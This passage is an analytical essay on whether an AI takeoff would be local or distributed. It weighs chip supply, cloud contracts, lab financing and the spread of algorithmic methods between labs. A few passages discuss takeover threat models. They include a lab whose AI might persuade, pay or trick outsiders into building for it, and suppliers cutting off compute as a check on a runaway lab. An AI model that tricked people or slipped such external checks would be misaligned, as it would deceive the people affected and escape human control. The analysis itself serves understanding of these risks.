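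His cluster was tiny by 2026 standards, which strengthens the argument if he was right about the software. Stewart reports an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million copies of a frontier model at once. Running nonstop, the copies would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. A lab with a tenth of those chips could match the hours of 14 to 72 million employees. If its own AI learned to get ten times as much done per hour, the lab would gain more than it could from any chip order that year, without needing anything more from ASML.

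This is the best reason to doubt that the supply chain rules out a local takeoff. It depends on whether research inside the labs can speed itself up without much extra compute for experiments. Yudkowsky saw that self-copying machines wouldn't by themselves give a group any means of governing, and the same limit applies here. A lab with brilliant software and no factories would have to get other people to build things for it, by persuading, paying or tricking them. Perhaps it could, but it would need trading partners just when they had most reason to be suspicious.

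### Dependence that all the labs share

For now this test points to a distributed takeoff, more clearly than the tests of compute and lead did. For a local result, a project would have to keep improving for two years without outside chips, power, data centres or money. A lab might last that long without new chips, but not without the rest. Google comes closest to the "neither" column, since it designs chips, owns data centres and earns its own money, but it couldn't replace TSMC or the memory makers. Suppliers also take a large part of the gains. Nvidia has kept more than 70 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs.

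Most of this dependence, however, is common to all five labs. If an earthquake or a blockade stopped TSMC's factories, every lab would lose its supply of new chips within months, and none would directly gain on the others. The stoppage would slow the whole takeoff. It might even help a leader with better methods, since followers could no longer make up for weaker methods by buying more chips.

Dependence on a particular supplier can hold one lab back while the others carry on. If Nvidia refused to sell to SpaceX or Meta, either would fall behind within a year or so. The same refusal would barely affect Google, and Anthropic, which probably gets about half of its compute from Amazon's chips, would be hurt less than most labs.

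## How cloud partners and investors bind the labs

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computers they use, while Google, Meta and SpaceX own much of theirs. The companies that rent computers to a lab often also own shares in it, lend it money and sell its models. The two groups overlap. Meta has signed large contracts since late 2025 to rent computers from Google, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and SpaceX now rents computers to Anthropic.

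A lab that rents its computing power could still produce a local takeoff. In one of Yudkowsky's examples from 2008, the AI grows by renting a bigger cloud. But a cloud provider can end the contract or raise its prices, and an investor can stop investing, so a lab that depends on them is easier to restrain than one with its own machines and money.

### Contracts and shareholdings

To go public in November 2026, Anthropic had to publish a prospectus describing its contracts. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes agreements with Microsoft, Google and Amazon that require minimum spending whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. Anthropic can leave only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach, although it can also drop Microsoft capacity that is never delivered. In an amended prospectus, Anthropic raised the Google minimum.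 It also reported purchase commitments and leases totaling $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, so its contracts are harder to establish. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists OpenAI contracts of about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. It also lists $248 billion that the two labs together have promised Amazon. Subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion leaves about $138 billion for OpenAI. The investments in the table come from Zinner, AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* and OpenAI's own announcements.

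| Lab | Partner | What the lab has agreed to spend | What the partner has invested or offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | $10 billion in March 2026, up to $20 billion more by December 2030 |
| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | $5 billion in April 2026, up to $15 billion more, and older loans |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion by May 2033 | Up to $5 billion, announced in November 2025 |
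| Anthropic | SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | None known |
| Anthropic | Nvidia | Uses Nvidia chips in rented data centres | Up to $10 billion, announced in November 2025 |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion, agreed in October 2025 | About 27 per cent of OpenAI's shares at that date |
| OpenAI | Oracle | About $300 billion | None known |
| OpenAI | Amazon | About $138 billion | Up to $50 billion, announced in February 2026 |
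| OpenAI | CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion, as of September 2025 | None known |
| OpenAI | Nvidia | Uses Nvidia chips in rented data centres | $30 billion, announced in February 2026 |

Nvidia sells chips to CoreWeave and owns part of it. Nvidia also owns part of two of the labs that rent from CoreWeave.

A supplier's investment in a lab can come straight back to the supplier as rent, so people often call such deals circular. But the rent is much larger than the investment. Anthropic has promised to spend $231 billion with Google and Amazon. The $50 billion they have offered it since March would cover only about a fifth of that, even if Anthropic drew the full amount. Customers and other investors have to supply the rest.

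The partners also pay in stages. Amazon's further $15 billion comes in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Google's further $20 billion depends partly on Anthropic's revenue. Google can postpone payments if revenue misses the targets, which is when Anthropic would need the money most.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell the labs' models to their own cloud customers, so a lab that fell out with one of these partners could lose some sales as well as some compute.

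### Renting from a rival

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that the original terms were $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, until May 2029, with a lower rate in May and June 2026.

By October the two companies' agreements had grown to as much as $120.5 billion, and Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, probably in December. That is about $37 billion a year, close to what Anthropic was spending on all its compute in the third quarter.

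Anthropic gains machines that are already running, when a new data centre would have taken a year or two to build. Colossus 1 alone added nearly a quarter to the computing power Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Anthropic pays heavily for this speed. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which it described as much more expensive than its multi-year ones.

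SpaceX gains a great deal of money. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*, even the original rent nearly matched the combined 2025 revenue of its rocket and satellite-internet businesses. Morningstar's calculation that the rent would repay the cost of SpaceX's AI infrastructure in under a month is hard to believe, because it uses a building cost of $2.7 million per megawatt, which almost certainly leaves out the chips. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, notes that chips and other equipment make up around 80 per cent of a data centre's cost.

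Each side could also hurt the other. Neither can cancel during an initial period, which ends in January 2027 for one agreement and in March for another. After that, either can leave with 90 days' notice. SpaceX could take the machines back to train Grok, or threaten to do so to raise the rent. PitchBook (2026) estimated, before the deal grew, that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. Anthropic would also have to find replacements in a market with few spare machines. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would have to find another tenant or another use for machines that had been earning it billions of dollars a month.

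The ninety-day notice period is about as long as Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in November. If Anthropic's AI began to speed up its own research and SpaceX noticed, SpaceX could give notice and remove a large part of Anthropic's compute before a year-long speed-up ended. A six-week speed-up, as in Yudkowsky's faster scenarios, would be over before the notice expired. SpaceX could break the contract and switch the machines off at once, but it would have to recognise what was happening and be willing to give up the rent.

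The rental is also evidence that SpaceX doesn't expect its own lab to pull far ahead of everyone else soon. If it did, it probably wouldn't rent its machines to a competitor. SpaceX seems to think the rent is worth more than anything its lab could do with the same chips, at least for now. Hanson expected this kind of ordinary trade, but it helps a leading lab get further ahead of a weaker one.

### Spending and revenue

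Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put its compute bill for 2026 at $50 billion in testimony, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI puts the industry's capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings) at close to $1 trillion a year.

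Anthropic's revenue now covers its compute costs. In the third quarter, it spent about 59 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, whereas in the first half of 2025 it spent about twice its revenue. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier. Anthropic still reported an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, but that included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

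Anthropic's much larger net loss, about $81 billion in the first half of 2026, is a poor guide to how much money it needs. Amazon holds old loans to Anthropic that can convert into shares. When Anthropic's value rises, those loans become worth more, and accounting rules require Anthropic to record the increase as a loss. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Anthropic valued the loans at $130.5 billion at the end of September, while Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion. Anthropic had to repay or convert only $6.2 billion of principal.

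OpenAI is further from covering its own costs. Its revenue had reached a rate of just over $40 billion a year by August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). At that rate, a year's revenue would be at least $9 billion less than it needs for its planned compute, even before it pays its staff. Anthropic had reportedly reached $65 billion a year by the end of July, but its figure is higher partly because it counts the full price of sales through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share.

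The gap is far wider for the industry as a whole. You and Bye cite an estimate that generative AI earns a little under $200 billion a year. Capital expenditure is about five times that.

The $800 billion difference isn't an annual loss. If the chips and buildings last five years on average, this year's purchases cost about $200 billion for each year of use, roughly equal to the revenue. The owners must also pay for power and staff, but some of the machines do other profitable work, such as choosing advertisements. The main problem is that the owners have to pay for the machines years before customers pay to use them. Spending is also still rising, so the cost of each year's use will rise too.

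### Who pays in the meantime

The hyperscalers pay for much of the construction with profits from older businesses, and their capital expenditure now takes most of those profits. Labs without an older business have to sell shares or borrow.

Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, according to youraireference.pages.dev (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that SpaceX raised a record $75 billion in a public share offering in June, and that Anthropic broke that record in November with $81.3 billion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts OpenAI's public offering in 2027.

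Suppliers also help the labs borrow. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind one Anthropic building programme. The largest part was $34.5 billion for Google's TPU chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. It uses the lease payments to repay its lenders. Broadcom, which works with Google on the chips, has promised to cover most of any loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying.

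The interest rates give a rough idea of how much this promise is worth. Lenders charge 5.75 per cent on the main part of the debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5 per cent on the part it doesn't. Some of the difference arises because the lenders with Broadcom's support are also repaid first. But lenders were willing to put $4.5 billion into the unsupported part, so they trust Anthropic to some extent.

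Before construction began, five project companies borrowed a further $15.2 billion to pay for data centres at five sites. They will rent the finished buildings to Fluidstack, which will provide the capacity to Anthropic. Google, a competitor of Anthropic, has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

Broadcom also offers credit. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement that lets Anthropic pay up to $42 billion of equipment rent with promissory notes instead of cash. The notes normally carry 9 per cent interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. After three years, Anthropic would owe about $1.31 billion for every $1 billion of rent it had paid this way.

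All these arrangements depend on investors who expect AI revenue to keep growing. On 5 November 2026, two days after the American midterm elections, the Nasdaq share index fell 5.5 per cent and the broader S&P 500 fell 4.4 per cent. Voters in ten states had decided 41 ballot measures on data centres, and in all but one they supported a restriction or ban. Mollman's *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (2026) reports that seven of the largest technology companies lost about $1 trillion in value that day, and that the Nasdaq regained only 1.1 per cent the next day. CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (2026) linked the fall to the election results and their effect on AI companies.

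A fall of that size does little direct harm to a lab. A company whose shares drop 5.5 per cent has to sell about 6 per cent more of them to raise the same amount. Only a much longer slump, or a market with no buyers, would stop a large lab from growing. Anthropic's offering two weeks later suggests that investors were still eager. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed their first day at just over $97, while the main American share indexes were at seven-month lows. That implies an offer price of about $83, compared with the $70 to $78 that Anthropic had estimated only days before in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

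The votes may matter more for where the labs can build. But funding can disappear faster than building sites can, and in a general slump several labs would lose it at once. Google and Meta could carry on longest because they have advertising profits.

### A year without outside money

Suppose a lab cannot sell shares or borrow for a year. Its figures are like Anthropic's in the third quarter of 2026, with quarterly revenue of $17 billion, compute costs of $10 billion and other cash costs of about $5.5 billion. It has $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, as Anthropic did before its share offering. To make the test hard, suppose that its revenue stops growing but its compute spending keeps quadrupling every year.

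| Quarter | Compute spending ($ billion) | Shortfall ($ billion) | Cash left ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1 | 2.6 | 119 |
| 2 | 20.0 | 8.5 | 111 |
| 3 | 28.3 | 16.8 | 94 |
| 4 | 40.0 | 28.5 | 66 |

The lab ends the year with more than half of its cash. It would run out in the sixth quarter, or in the seventh if it also had the $81 billion that Anthropic has since raised. If revenue doubled over the year instead of staying flat, the total shortfall would fall to about $18 billion. A lab that started with $20 billion and had flat revenue would run out in the third quarter.

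The lab could also stop increasing its compute. It would then earn about $1.5 billion more than it spent each quarter and could operate indefinitely. But by the end of the year, a rival that could still raise money might be spending four times as much on compute. A large lab that ran out of funding would probably fall behind the leaders long before it had to close.

Anthropic would find it harder to stop growing, because it has already promised to spend more. Its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year over the terms of the contracts. The SpaceX rental adds $37 billion, bringing the total to $71 billion, slightly more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The rental is the part it could cancel, and doing so in early 2027 would remove more than half of the bill by that summer.

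A freeze in lending would also hurt a lab with plenty of cash, because developers borrow to build data centres one or two years before a lab moves in. If they couldn't borrow, the lab might find no new buildings to rent in 2028, even with growing revenue. It could try to finance them itself, and Anthropic has started to buy some equipment for data centres that other companies run. But financing the buildings would use up the lab's reserves much faster than renting them.

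A shortage of money therefore restrains a lab less than a shortage of chips does, at least in Anthropic's case. Under the dependence test, a lab must be able to last two years without outside money, and a lab with $200 billion could come close. But the test also requires it to do without other companies' chips, power and data centres, and it would spend nearly all of the $200 billion on those.

### What a partner gains if a rival wins

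Amazon is the clearest case of shared ownership, the factor on Hanson's list that makes firms mind less when another firm wins. Its stake in Anthropic, including the old loans, was worth $238.7 billion at the end of September by its own valuation. That is more than twice the minimum Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon, so Amazon may well have more to gain as a shareholder than as a cloud provider. Amazon is also investing in OpenAI, so it would do well if either company took most of the AI market, even though its own lab is well behind both.

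Google has mixed interests because it owns a leading lab and a stake in Anthropic. Its agreement with Anthropic limits that stake to 14.99 per cent, although Google can waive the limit. Suppose Google DeepMind and Anthropic compete for $100 of profit. Google keeps all $100 if its own lab wins and at most about $15 if Anthropic does, plus whatever it earns from renting out chips. Google would much rather win, but it would lose less money if Anthropic won than if a company in which it had no stake did. Google also bought a stake in SpaceX in 2015, which gives it an interest in a second rival.

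The partners' stakes give them little power over Anthropic. Most of them hold non-voting shares. An independent trust can choose most of the directors, and a company owned by the founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Google and Amazon can gain from Anthropic's success but cannot order it to share a discovery or slow down. They could still put pressure on it through contracts and loans.

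Hanson also expected a winner's suppliers to share its gains. Anthropic's suppliers now gain a lot, since it spends about 59 cents of every dollar it earns on compute. The figure had fallen to 48 cents in the second quarter, before Anthropic started renting so much compute at short notice.

A takeoff could reduce the share of a lab's revenue that goes to its suppliers. If Anthropic's AI became so useful that its revenue rose tenfold while its compute costs stayed at $10 billion a quarter, the suppliers' share would fall from 59 cents of each dollar to 6. Costs could stay flat because long-term contracts fix much of what suppliers can charge. Suppliers would gain more later if Anthropic needed extra machines or had to renew its leases. Those with stakes in Anthropic would also share in its profits, but a supplier without one, like SpaceX, would receive only rent. A sharp fall in the suppliers'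 share while one lab's revenue soared would suggest a local takeoff.

The suppliers also differ in how much they depend on the lab. Cape Fear Advisors compared the yearly value of Anthropic's contract with each supplier to that supplier's total revenue. The contract equals about 63 per cent of revenue at SpaceX and 39 per cent at Broadcom, but only 4 per cent at Google's parent company, 2 per cent at Microsoft and 1.5 per cent at Amazon. The three largest cloud companies could afford to lose Anthropic as a customer, and would notice the fall in the value of their stakes far more than the lost revenue, but for the smaller suppliers, refusing to sell would be a desperate step.

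### Five rivals or one bloc

These ties can also support a more worrying view, that the five competing labs are parts of one large business group rather than separate firms. A handful of companies own the data centres, lend to the labs, hold their shares and sell their models. Each has good reason to keep the others solvent. If OpenAI failed, Oracle would lose a customer that had promised it $300 billion. An outsider would have to compete with all of them for chips and money.

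The figures for signed contracts seem to support this. AIStockWire finds that OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89 per cent of $1.57 trillion in contracts for AI compute. But the total leaves out machines that companies build for themselves, so it misses most of Google's and Meta's compute. It also counts some contracts at their maximum value, which the buyer may never spend. The two labs used only about 18 per cent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025.

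The labs and their partners make their own decisions and often compete. Treating them as a single project would make the takeoff local, since the five hyperscalers own about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute. But the labs bid against each other for machines, Google rents chips to Anthropic while trying to take its customers, and Amazon backs two rival labs. Shared interests might stop these companies from ruining one another, but that is much less than pooling their research.

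Microsoft and OpenAI come closer than any other pair to being one project. Under terms they announced in October 2025, Microsoft owned over a quarter of OpenAI and could use its models and products until 2032. Access to a partner's work matters more here than a large shareholding, because it lets improvements pass from one company to the other. Yet OpenAI also rents compute from Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave, and Microsoft has invested in Anthropic. Even together, Microsoft and OpenAI would have less than half of the world's AI compute. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together own only about a third.

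## How quickly improvements spread from one lab to others

A lab can benefit from a rival's work even if the two don't pool their research. It can hire the researchers behind a discovery, read their papers, copy their product, or try whatever has turned out to work. If most discoveries reach other labs within months, a lab will struggle to outgrow the rest of the world even if its AI makes several large discoveries in a row.

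Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks why the country that knows most doesn't get further ahead every year, if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. His explanation is that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by 3, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. Our ancestors, on the other hand, kept increasing their lead over chimpanzees, because their useful mutations never reached the chimpanzee gene pool. A local takeoff is more likely if improvements stay within one AI project, as they did within our ancestors' species, than if they spread between projects as knowledge does between countries.

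In 2008 Yudkowsky expected AI projects to share little, while Hanson expected common standards to make leaked information easier to use. By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved partly towards Hanson's view. Chess programs had improved faster once their developers shared code, and he now thought a distributed takeoff was conceivable. He still leaned towards a local one, mainly because he expected the gains from an AI improving itself to outweigh any leaks.

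Designs have since converged, as Hanson expected. Nearly every leading language model is a Transformer, so a technique that works in one lab will probably work in another. It is harder to transfer what a model has learned. Yudkowsky's sketch of an extremely local takeoff included AIs that could relearn lessons from a large dataset more easily than they could trade learned content directly. That describes today's models well, but the dataset can now consist of answers from a rival lab's model.

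### Papers and people

For years labs published most of their methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used to build two open-weight models of 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 he listed for DeepSeek-V3, and even that probably overstates its share, because developers tend to cite their own work.

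Labs now publish much less of what they learn. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, left out the model's size, design, training data and compute, and cited competition as one reason. A more recent example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got unusual access to Anthropic's internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes its rivals don't have this information yet.

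Methods also spread when researchers change labs. According to Contrary Research, Anthropic's founders in 2021 were former OpenAI staff, including its vice-president of research, Dario Amodei, along with Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. Kaplan was lead author on OpenAI's 2020 paper on how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text, so Anthropic began with one of the field's leading experts on that question. Five years later, Anthropic was competing with OpenAI for first place.

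Hiring researchers from rival labs doesn't always help a lab catch up quickly. In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited a group of researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, reportedly with some enormous pay packages. Meta released its first model to match GPT-5 about nine months later, in April 2026. The new staff had to rebuild what they knew on different machines and software, and they had no access to anything their old employers had discovered since they left.

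Labs can't easily stop employees from leaving for competitors, because California, where most labs are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar this. Labs can split a secret among several teams so that no single person takes all of it, but this slows their own research.

### Open weights, copied answers and theft

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can study its design in full. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, closely followed the design of DeepSeek-V3, which came out seven months earlier. The download doesn't include the training data or a record of failed experiments, but developers like DeepSeek often publish a detailed report alongside it. Designs still spread easily this way, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the parameters of their best models, so open-weight releases mostly help the labs behind them catch up with one another.

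In Yudkowsky's sketch of a distributed takeoff, AIs keep few innovations secret because they could gain more by selling them. The labs, however, can earn income and keep their innovations secret by selling a model's answers without revealing how they made the model. But another developer can train its own model on those answers to copy the original's abilities, a technique called distillation.

In March 2023 researchers at Stanford used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 example instructions and answers for under $500. They trained a small Llama model on these examples. The resulting model, Alpaca, behaved much like OpenAI's model on simple requests. Companies may have since used this method, called distillation, on a much larger scale. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek later denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, though it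 accepted that the web text it trained on might have included some of OpenAI's outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

Labs respond by closing suspicious accounts and hiding most of a model's reasoning, which is more useful to a copier than the final answer. This can make distillation slower and more expensive, but labs can't prevent it while they sell to the public. Distillation is also a limited way to overtake a leader, because a copier learns what the leader's released model can do but little about how to train a better one.

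A thief can take a lab's methods or its models' parameters. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files while secretly working with Chinese companies. Many of the files were about Google's AI chips and the software that runs them. A year earlier, Meta had given approved researchers the parameters of its first Llama model, and somebody posted them online within about a week. This was closer to a breach of Meta's terms than a theft, but it still released everything the training run had produced. It is very hard to say how common theft is, because we know only about cases that failed or became public.

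### Knowing that something is possible

A rival lab may need to know only that an improvement works in order to reproduce it. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, it didn't publish the training method, but it did publish charts showing that the model's answers kept improving with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more time to think. Competitors could tell from these where to look. DeepSeek described a working method when it released R1 in January 2025, and by June Microsoft, LG of South Korea and Mistral of France all had reasoning models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found that record scores after September 2024 rose slightly faster than the earlier trend, which they attributed to how widely and quickly developers adopted the idea.

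OpenAI gave its rivals another hint in November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Pachocki acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that the loss barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. Rivals now know that large gains are possible in pretraining, which had seemed to stall, although they don't know how to get them.

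Anthropic seems to have improved its pretraining as well. In a comment on a LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov guessed from Anthropic's own loss figures that new pretraining methods had made its compute about three times as effective in 2026. If he is right, both labs improved pretraining within a year of each other, and neither published its method. Outsiders can't tell whether information leaked or the labs made their improvements independently. This hardly matters for judging whether a takeoff is local or distributed, because neither lab has the gain to itself.

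A lab can keep this kind of news to itself only by using a discovery internally without selling or announcing the result. Labs have cut back on sharing through papers more than through any other channel, but improvements still spread freely when staff change labs and when other labs see a working product.

### How little compute a frontier model needs

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) answered OpenAI on 4 December with Anthropic's loss figures. He also said that recent growth in what models can do had come mostly from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that give the same ability for less compute. According to Kaplan, Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish's comment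 that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute the models had used, and that some had used much less. The total includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*.

The claim is about most of the models, so, as Nesov pointed out, it would still be true if the largest ones, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, had used more than 10²⁶ operations. We therefore can't assume that Anthropic trained its record-holder with fewer than that.

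Even so, 10²⁶ operations is not very many by the standards of a big lab. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job might get 40 per cent of that. The whole run would then take 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours:

- About 29,000 H100s could finish it in 100 days.
- At an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour for each chip, it would cost about $170 million.
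- Anthropic's whole estimated fleet at the end of 2025 could have done it in two and a half days.
- Huawei's data centre at Horinger, with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, could do it in about five weeks, if its chips ran as efficiently.

Many companies and most rich governments could pay for that, but they don't know how to use it to produce a frontier model.

Better methods can also raise a model's ability without making it better at predicting text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, because o3 was a reasoning model. Anthropic didn't test all these models in the same way, but a 12-point gap is large.

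### Measuring algorithmic progress

Ho and colleagues estimated how fast methods improve by fitting a simple equation to models' scores on many benchmarks:

C = k log F + b

C is a model's ability, F is the number of operations used to train it, and b represents the quality of the methods. To find k, which is how much ability rises with compute alone, they compared larger and smaller models from the same Llama family, which Meta had trained with the same methods. They got an average of 0.168. Among the best models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell each year by a factor of

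e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This is a rough number. The three Llama families gave very different values of k, and the yearly gain could be anywhere from 1 (no gain) to 50.

The same figures provide a check on Kaplan's claim. The ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year in total, so better methods account for 54 per cent of the rise. Across the full range of uncertainty, the share could be from about a fifth to nine-tenths. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60 to 80 per cent. "Dominated" reasonably describes Anthropic's recent experience, but the evidence for the whole field supports something more like "contributed more than half".

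### What a secret method would be worth

If methods improve sixfold a year, a lab that is six months behind in methods alone needs about 2.4 times as much compute to train an equally good model. A lab one year behind needs six times as much, and a lab two years behind needs 36 times as much. The $170 million run would therefore cost about $1 billion for a lab one year behind and $6 billion for a lab two years behind. The $6 billion run would need about a million H100s for 100 days, which is all the computing power Meta's lab had at the end of 2025.

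A rich follower could make up for a one-year gap in methods by spending more on compute. Hardly any lab could do that for a two-year gap, and GPT-4.5 suggests that money can't close some gaps. Yudkowsky noted that if algorithms matter more than hardware, a project should care most about having the smartest researchers. A lab with a few people who kept finding better methods and told nobody about them could gain a lead that its rivals couldn't erase with their data centres.

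But if the same methods leak, poorer labs gain the most, because they lacked the resources to make up for not knowing them. backslashN saw this as bad news for international agreements that would publish all new methods and rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since a small, unmonitored cluster may soon be enough to use those methods. Someone concluded in a reply that secret projects would be easier than the planners had assumed.

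Followers seem to gain on leaders quickly. *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that the compute needed to match an existing model's ability may fall 60-fold a year. Commenters on the post read some of the data as implying a 16- to 26-fold fall, and one thought even this was too high. A rate well above sixfold a year would make sense if followers are doing something leaders can't, most obviously distilling a stronger model.

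### Finding a method and using it

Whether compute or know-how is scarcer depends on how much compute it takes to discover new methods. Barnett added up the compute used in the paper that introduced each innovation on his list. The experiments behind the original Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single H100 could now do in a little over a day. FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of the Transformer, needed hardware equal to about three H100s. A researcher with eight H100s could have produced about half of the 36 innovations.

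Barnett's count understates the compute that discovery takes because it includes only successful experiments in published papers. It leaves out failures, much of the later testing at scale, and everything that closed labs kept to themselves. The compute used to develop new innovations was also growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding those that needed almost none. If that trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. OpenAI could run more than a thousand such projects at once on the chips it had in 2025, while a university department might struggle to run one.

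Getting the full benefit of a method can take more compute than finding it. For example, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that it was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017.

Their experiments also suggest that small secrets help less in combination than their separate gains imply. Multiplying the separate gains from all the changes they tested gives a 21.7-fold improvement, but together the changes produced only a 7.9-fold improvement. A follower that lacks a handful of the leader's minor tricks may therefore not be very far behind, though it could be if it lacks a successor to the Transformer.

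Compute and know-how play different roles in these results. A company with a few hundred million dollars can now afford the final training run, so know-how is the scarcer input at that stage. But a lab needs a great many experiments to produce new know-how, and Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. This explains why Anthropic's spending on compute has grown fourfold a year while most of its training runs have stayed modest. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which progress is proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 times experimental compute to the power of 0.45. Under this model, a lab with equally good researchers but a tenth of a rival's compute would make discoveries about 35 per cent as fast, and could keep up only if the rest of the rival's discoveries leaked.

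### Scoring the test

Improvements up to 2025 spread fast enough to fit a distributed takeoff. Reasoning models, the largest advance of the period, spread from OpenAI to a Chinese competitor in about four months and to companies on three continents within nine months. No comparable advance stayed inside one project for the two years that a local takeoff requires.

The methods of 2026 are harder to score because the labs describe so few of them. Open-weight models still match the leaders' scores seven or eight months later, so much of the ability spreads, but it may spread through distillation without the methods themselves spreading. If only OpenAI, Anthropic and perhaps Google have the new pretraining methods a year from now, the result will change to "neither", and the trend seems to be in that direction.

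The best sign that methods were starting to leak less between labs would be a growing difference in how much compute two labs need to reach the same ability. If a follower needed three times as many operations as the leader had used to reach the same score, its methods would be about seven months behind, assuming methods become six times as efficient each year. A ratio of six would mean a lag of one year, and a ratio of 36 would mean two years, enough to call the takeoff local. McCandlish believes Anthropic already trains more efficiently than its peers, though he admits he can't see their figures. Outsiders couldn't attempt the comparison until December 2026, and to make it they still need exact figures for individual models from more than one lab.

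Benchmarks alone are a less reliable measure of how quickly improvements spread, because followers can fall behind simply for lack of chips. It would be stronger evidence that improvements spread slowly if a lab with as much compute as the leader and some of the leader's former staff tried for a year to reproduce a publicly known result and failed.

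## Whether AI research is speeding itself up inside the labs

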